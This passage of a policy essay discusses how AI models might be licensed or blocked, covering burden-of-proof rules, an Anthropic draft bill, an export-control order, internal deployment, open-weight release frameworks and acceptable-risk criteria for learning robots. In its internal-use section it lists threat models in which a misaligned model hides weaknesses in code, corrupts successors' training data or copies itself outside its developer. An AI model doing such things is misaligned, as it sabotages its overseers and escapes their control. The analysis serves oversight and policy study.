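The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style approval works best for applications, where a regulator can test whether a product does what it is supposed to do. It says that identifying all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance may be impossible, and that the rules that protect the financial system from collapse may be a better guide. It takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but it insists that regulators demand evidence of benefits as well as safety, because otherwise they have nothing to weigh the risks against.

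However, approving only applications would leave a large gap, because a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with malware will not seek approval the way a hospital might for a diagnostic tool. Approving the model could address that danger, but only by checking it against particular limits and attaching conditions. A licence for a general-purpose model would therefore show that the model had passed certain tests, whereas FDA approval means that the regulator found a product's benefits to outweigh its risks.

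Opponents think licensing would do more harm than good. The AI Now Institute quotes an essay in which Thierer and Chilson call it a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts such proposals with the Trump administration's "try-first" policy. Delaying a release can lead to deaths. If a model would help researchers find a treatment a year sooner, a year of review would make patients wait a year longer for it. But applying this argument to a particular model requires evidence that the model has such benefits, which developers rarely provide.

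### What the burden of proof changes

Under a licensing scheme, a model stays off the market until its developer shows that it is safe enough. The alternative is to let developers release models unless the government shows that they are too dangerous. As with transvaginal mesh, the choice matters when the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose developers build 100 models. The evidence shows that 50 are safe enough and 10 are too dangerous. For the other 40 it is inconclusive, and 4 of these are in fact too dangerous:

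| Rule | Models released | Dangerous models released | Safe models kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must show safety | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Government must show danger | 90 | 4 | 0 |

Requiring developers to show that a model is safe is better if releasing one dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as withholding one safe model. A ratio that high is much easier to believe when the danger is a pandemic than when it is bad translations.

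The rule on who has to prove safety or danger also affects how much evidence there is. The AI Now Institute cites Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. A company that has to prove safety will pay for studies, but it has less reason to look for problems if the government has to prove danger, even though the company has the best access to the model.

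Deadlines can also shift the burden of proof. *Certified Safe* notes that after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe one. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company's accompanying framework would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

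That same week, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used an existing power to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

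The episode showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, far faster than anyone could collect a recalled medicine. It also showed the risk of letting a government act without having to prove its case. The order relied on an unprecedented use of export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Outsiders had little published evidence to help them judge whether the danger justified it.

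In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that:

- the risk is foreseeable and imminent,
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and
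- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That omission may matter less than it seems, because the department's whole case would be about that harm.

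The requirement that the risk be imminent is a more serious problem. If a model can help novices make a biological weapon, an attack may not be imminent until some group starts work on a weapon, and the government may not know about that group. The draft would therefore make it hardest to withdraw the model before that work starts, when withdrawal would do the most good.

The draft also relies on evaluators who register with the department but need no licence, and developers may pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set standards for evaluators. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better in some respects, including its rules on company security and on AI that automates research.

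A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim thinks the company wrote the bill to protect itself after the government targeted it.

Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved, since officials can make mistakes or punish a company they dislike. But a law could provide that protection without requiring an imminent catastrophe. For example, it could let the government suspend a model for a few weeks, then require the government to publish its reasons and defend them in court. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough to return.

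### Limited release and internal use

A developer can also restrict a model voluntarily. Anthropic first used Claude Mythos Preview internally, then gave access to a small group of customers, and did not offer it to the public. Anthropic judged this restriction strong enough that its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) left out the ways the model could cause harm through customers' use.

Anthropic's staff used the model heavily to write code, generate data and help train other models, sometimes with little human involvement. Anthropic examined six ways a misaligned model could misuse this position, including hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself outside the company. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered.

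Internal use has some of the advantages of a bounded use. The company knows who the users are, can record what the model does and can switch it off, and outside criminals cannot get access by opening an account. These advantages are large for a model that is good at breaking into computers, and they may give other organisations time to fix their software.

But "inside the company" describes where a product is used and leaves its purpose undefined. A device manufacturer could not satisfy the FDA by naming the hospital where it intended an implant to be used. Mythos Preview could work on almost any technical task, so Anthropic still could not list everything it might do.

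An internal model can also harm people outside the company. It could corrupt the training of its successor, which the public may eventually use. The people harmed probably would not know that the internal model existed, and could not refuse the risk. Access restrictions can also fail, as the gap in Anthropic's safeguards on contractor platforms showed. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

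A company could bring its internal use of a model closer to an intended use by limiting the model's tasks. It might let the model search for flaws in existing software, but not write the code that trains the next model. It could then test the model on the permitted task, estimate how often reviewers miss a mistake, and stop using it if the errors increase.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would cover none of this. *Certified Safe* describes one solution, which is authorisation before training. Another is the rule on acceptable risk in the EU's Code of Practice, which covers use as well as release.

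### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or recall the copies, so it loses most of the tools that keep its acceptance of the residual risk provisional. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines what a developer can do instead. The framework was developed jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models.

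The framework starts with the benefits of publishing a model's weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model and check the developer's claims. Hospitals and firms can run it on their own computers without sending sensitive data elsewhere. Communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and defenders can use it to find flaws in their software. Publication also spreads control over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

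Some of these benefits do not require full publication. A developer could give trusted researchers supervised access to the weights. But a clinic with no reliable internet connection needs a copy it can run locally, so restricting access would remove some of the benefits of open weights.

The main danger is that other people can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can do this and publish the result for everyone else to download, including criminals who lack the expertise to do it themselves. A developer therefore has to assess the most dangerous version that somebody could make, not the version it releases. For this reason, the framework recommends treating a published model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

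Safeguards that survive such changes are still rare. In research the framework cites, training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of some methods of making it forget dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because the model never learns it. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

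Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after others modify the model. The developer should restrict a model in the yellow zone or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a model in the red zone. If someone discovers that a published model belongs in the red zone, only indirect measures remain, such as asking hosting platforms to remove copies.

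Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of concern about harmful uses. Selected security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and it published the weights last. An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose publishing the weights would bring $10 billion a year more in benefits than hosting the model. If a dangerous ability came to light, it would do $10 billion of damage if the model were hosted, because the developer could withdraw it, but $500 billion if the weights were published. Waiting a year would forgo $10 billion in benefits and could prevent $490 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile if the chance of discovering such an ability in that year is more than about 2%.

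This assumes that a year of hosted use would reveal the ability, but the safeguards on a hosted model can hide what it would do without them. The framework therefore also advises developers to attack their own models before publication by retraining them to be as dangerous as possible.

The framework does not specify how to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it acknowledges that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. It also leaves out the danger of people losing control of AI systems, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse. That reason is doubtful, because if a model did start to act against people's intentions, it would matter a great deal whether anyone could switch off every copy.

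### Limited, justified and modifiable risk

Roboticists face a similar problem with robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. The designer may know that a robot will work in a museum, but not which skills it will learn there. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that such robots will sometimes act against human values whatever their designers do. They consider the remaining risk acceptable only if it meets three conditions.

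It must be *limited*, meaning that there are credible limits to the harm the robot can do. This depends on the probability and severity of harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms could add up. The paper compares this to a playground, where children will fall but the builder can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft.

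The residual risk must be justified. Even a small risk can be unfair if it falls entirely on workers who had no say in it. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish a risk that people tolerate from one that is ethically acceptable, since people may tolerate a risk only because they lack information or alternatives. Whoever imposes the risk must be able to defend it publicly, and the people exposed need protection and a way to get redress.

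Finally, the assessment must be *modifiable*, because a judgment that was right when a playground opened may not stay right. As summers get hotter, equipment that used to be safe has started to burn children.

The paper proposes to meet these conditions by introducing robots in four steps, as a controlled social experiment:

1. Developers test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities. A robot with eyes that cannot see, for example, may mislead people.
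2. Experts on a particular setting, such as a hospital, list what could go wrong there and decide whether the robot may enter.
3. An organisation lets the robot learn gradually under supervision, and works out which learned behaviours to permit.
4. People may use the robot at home, but only for its assigned role and within the permitted behaviours.

This is a better account of acceptable risk than a single threshold because it covers who bears the risk and what happens when circumstances change. But it still needs a bounded use. By the time the robot reaches someone's home, it has an assigned role and a list of permitted behaviours, which come close to an intended use. The four steps are a way to find that use through experience instead of stating it at the start.

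Van Lier and colleagues leave language models to future work and do not specify who would supervise the steps. A hosted model with few users and narrow permissions could plausibly meet the first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet, because the people a model endangers may be anywhere in the world and have no way to obtain redress.

A model with published weights fails the third condition in practice, because its developer can keep revising its assessment, but a revision has no effect unless someone can still act on it. Even for a hosted model, each release step has to last long enough to produce evidence. A museum can supervise one robot for a year before buying another, but a developer can give a new model to millions of people in a day.
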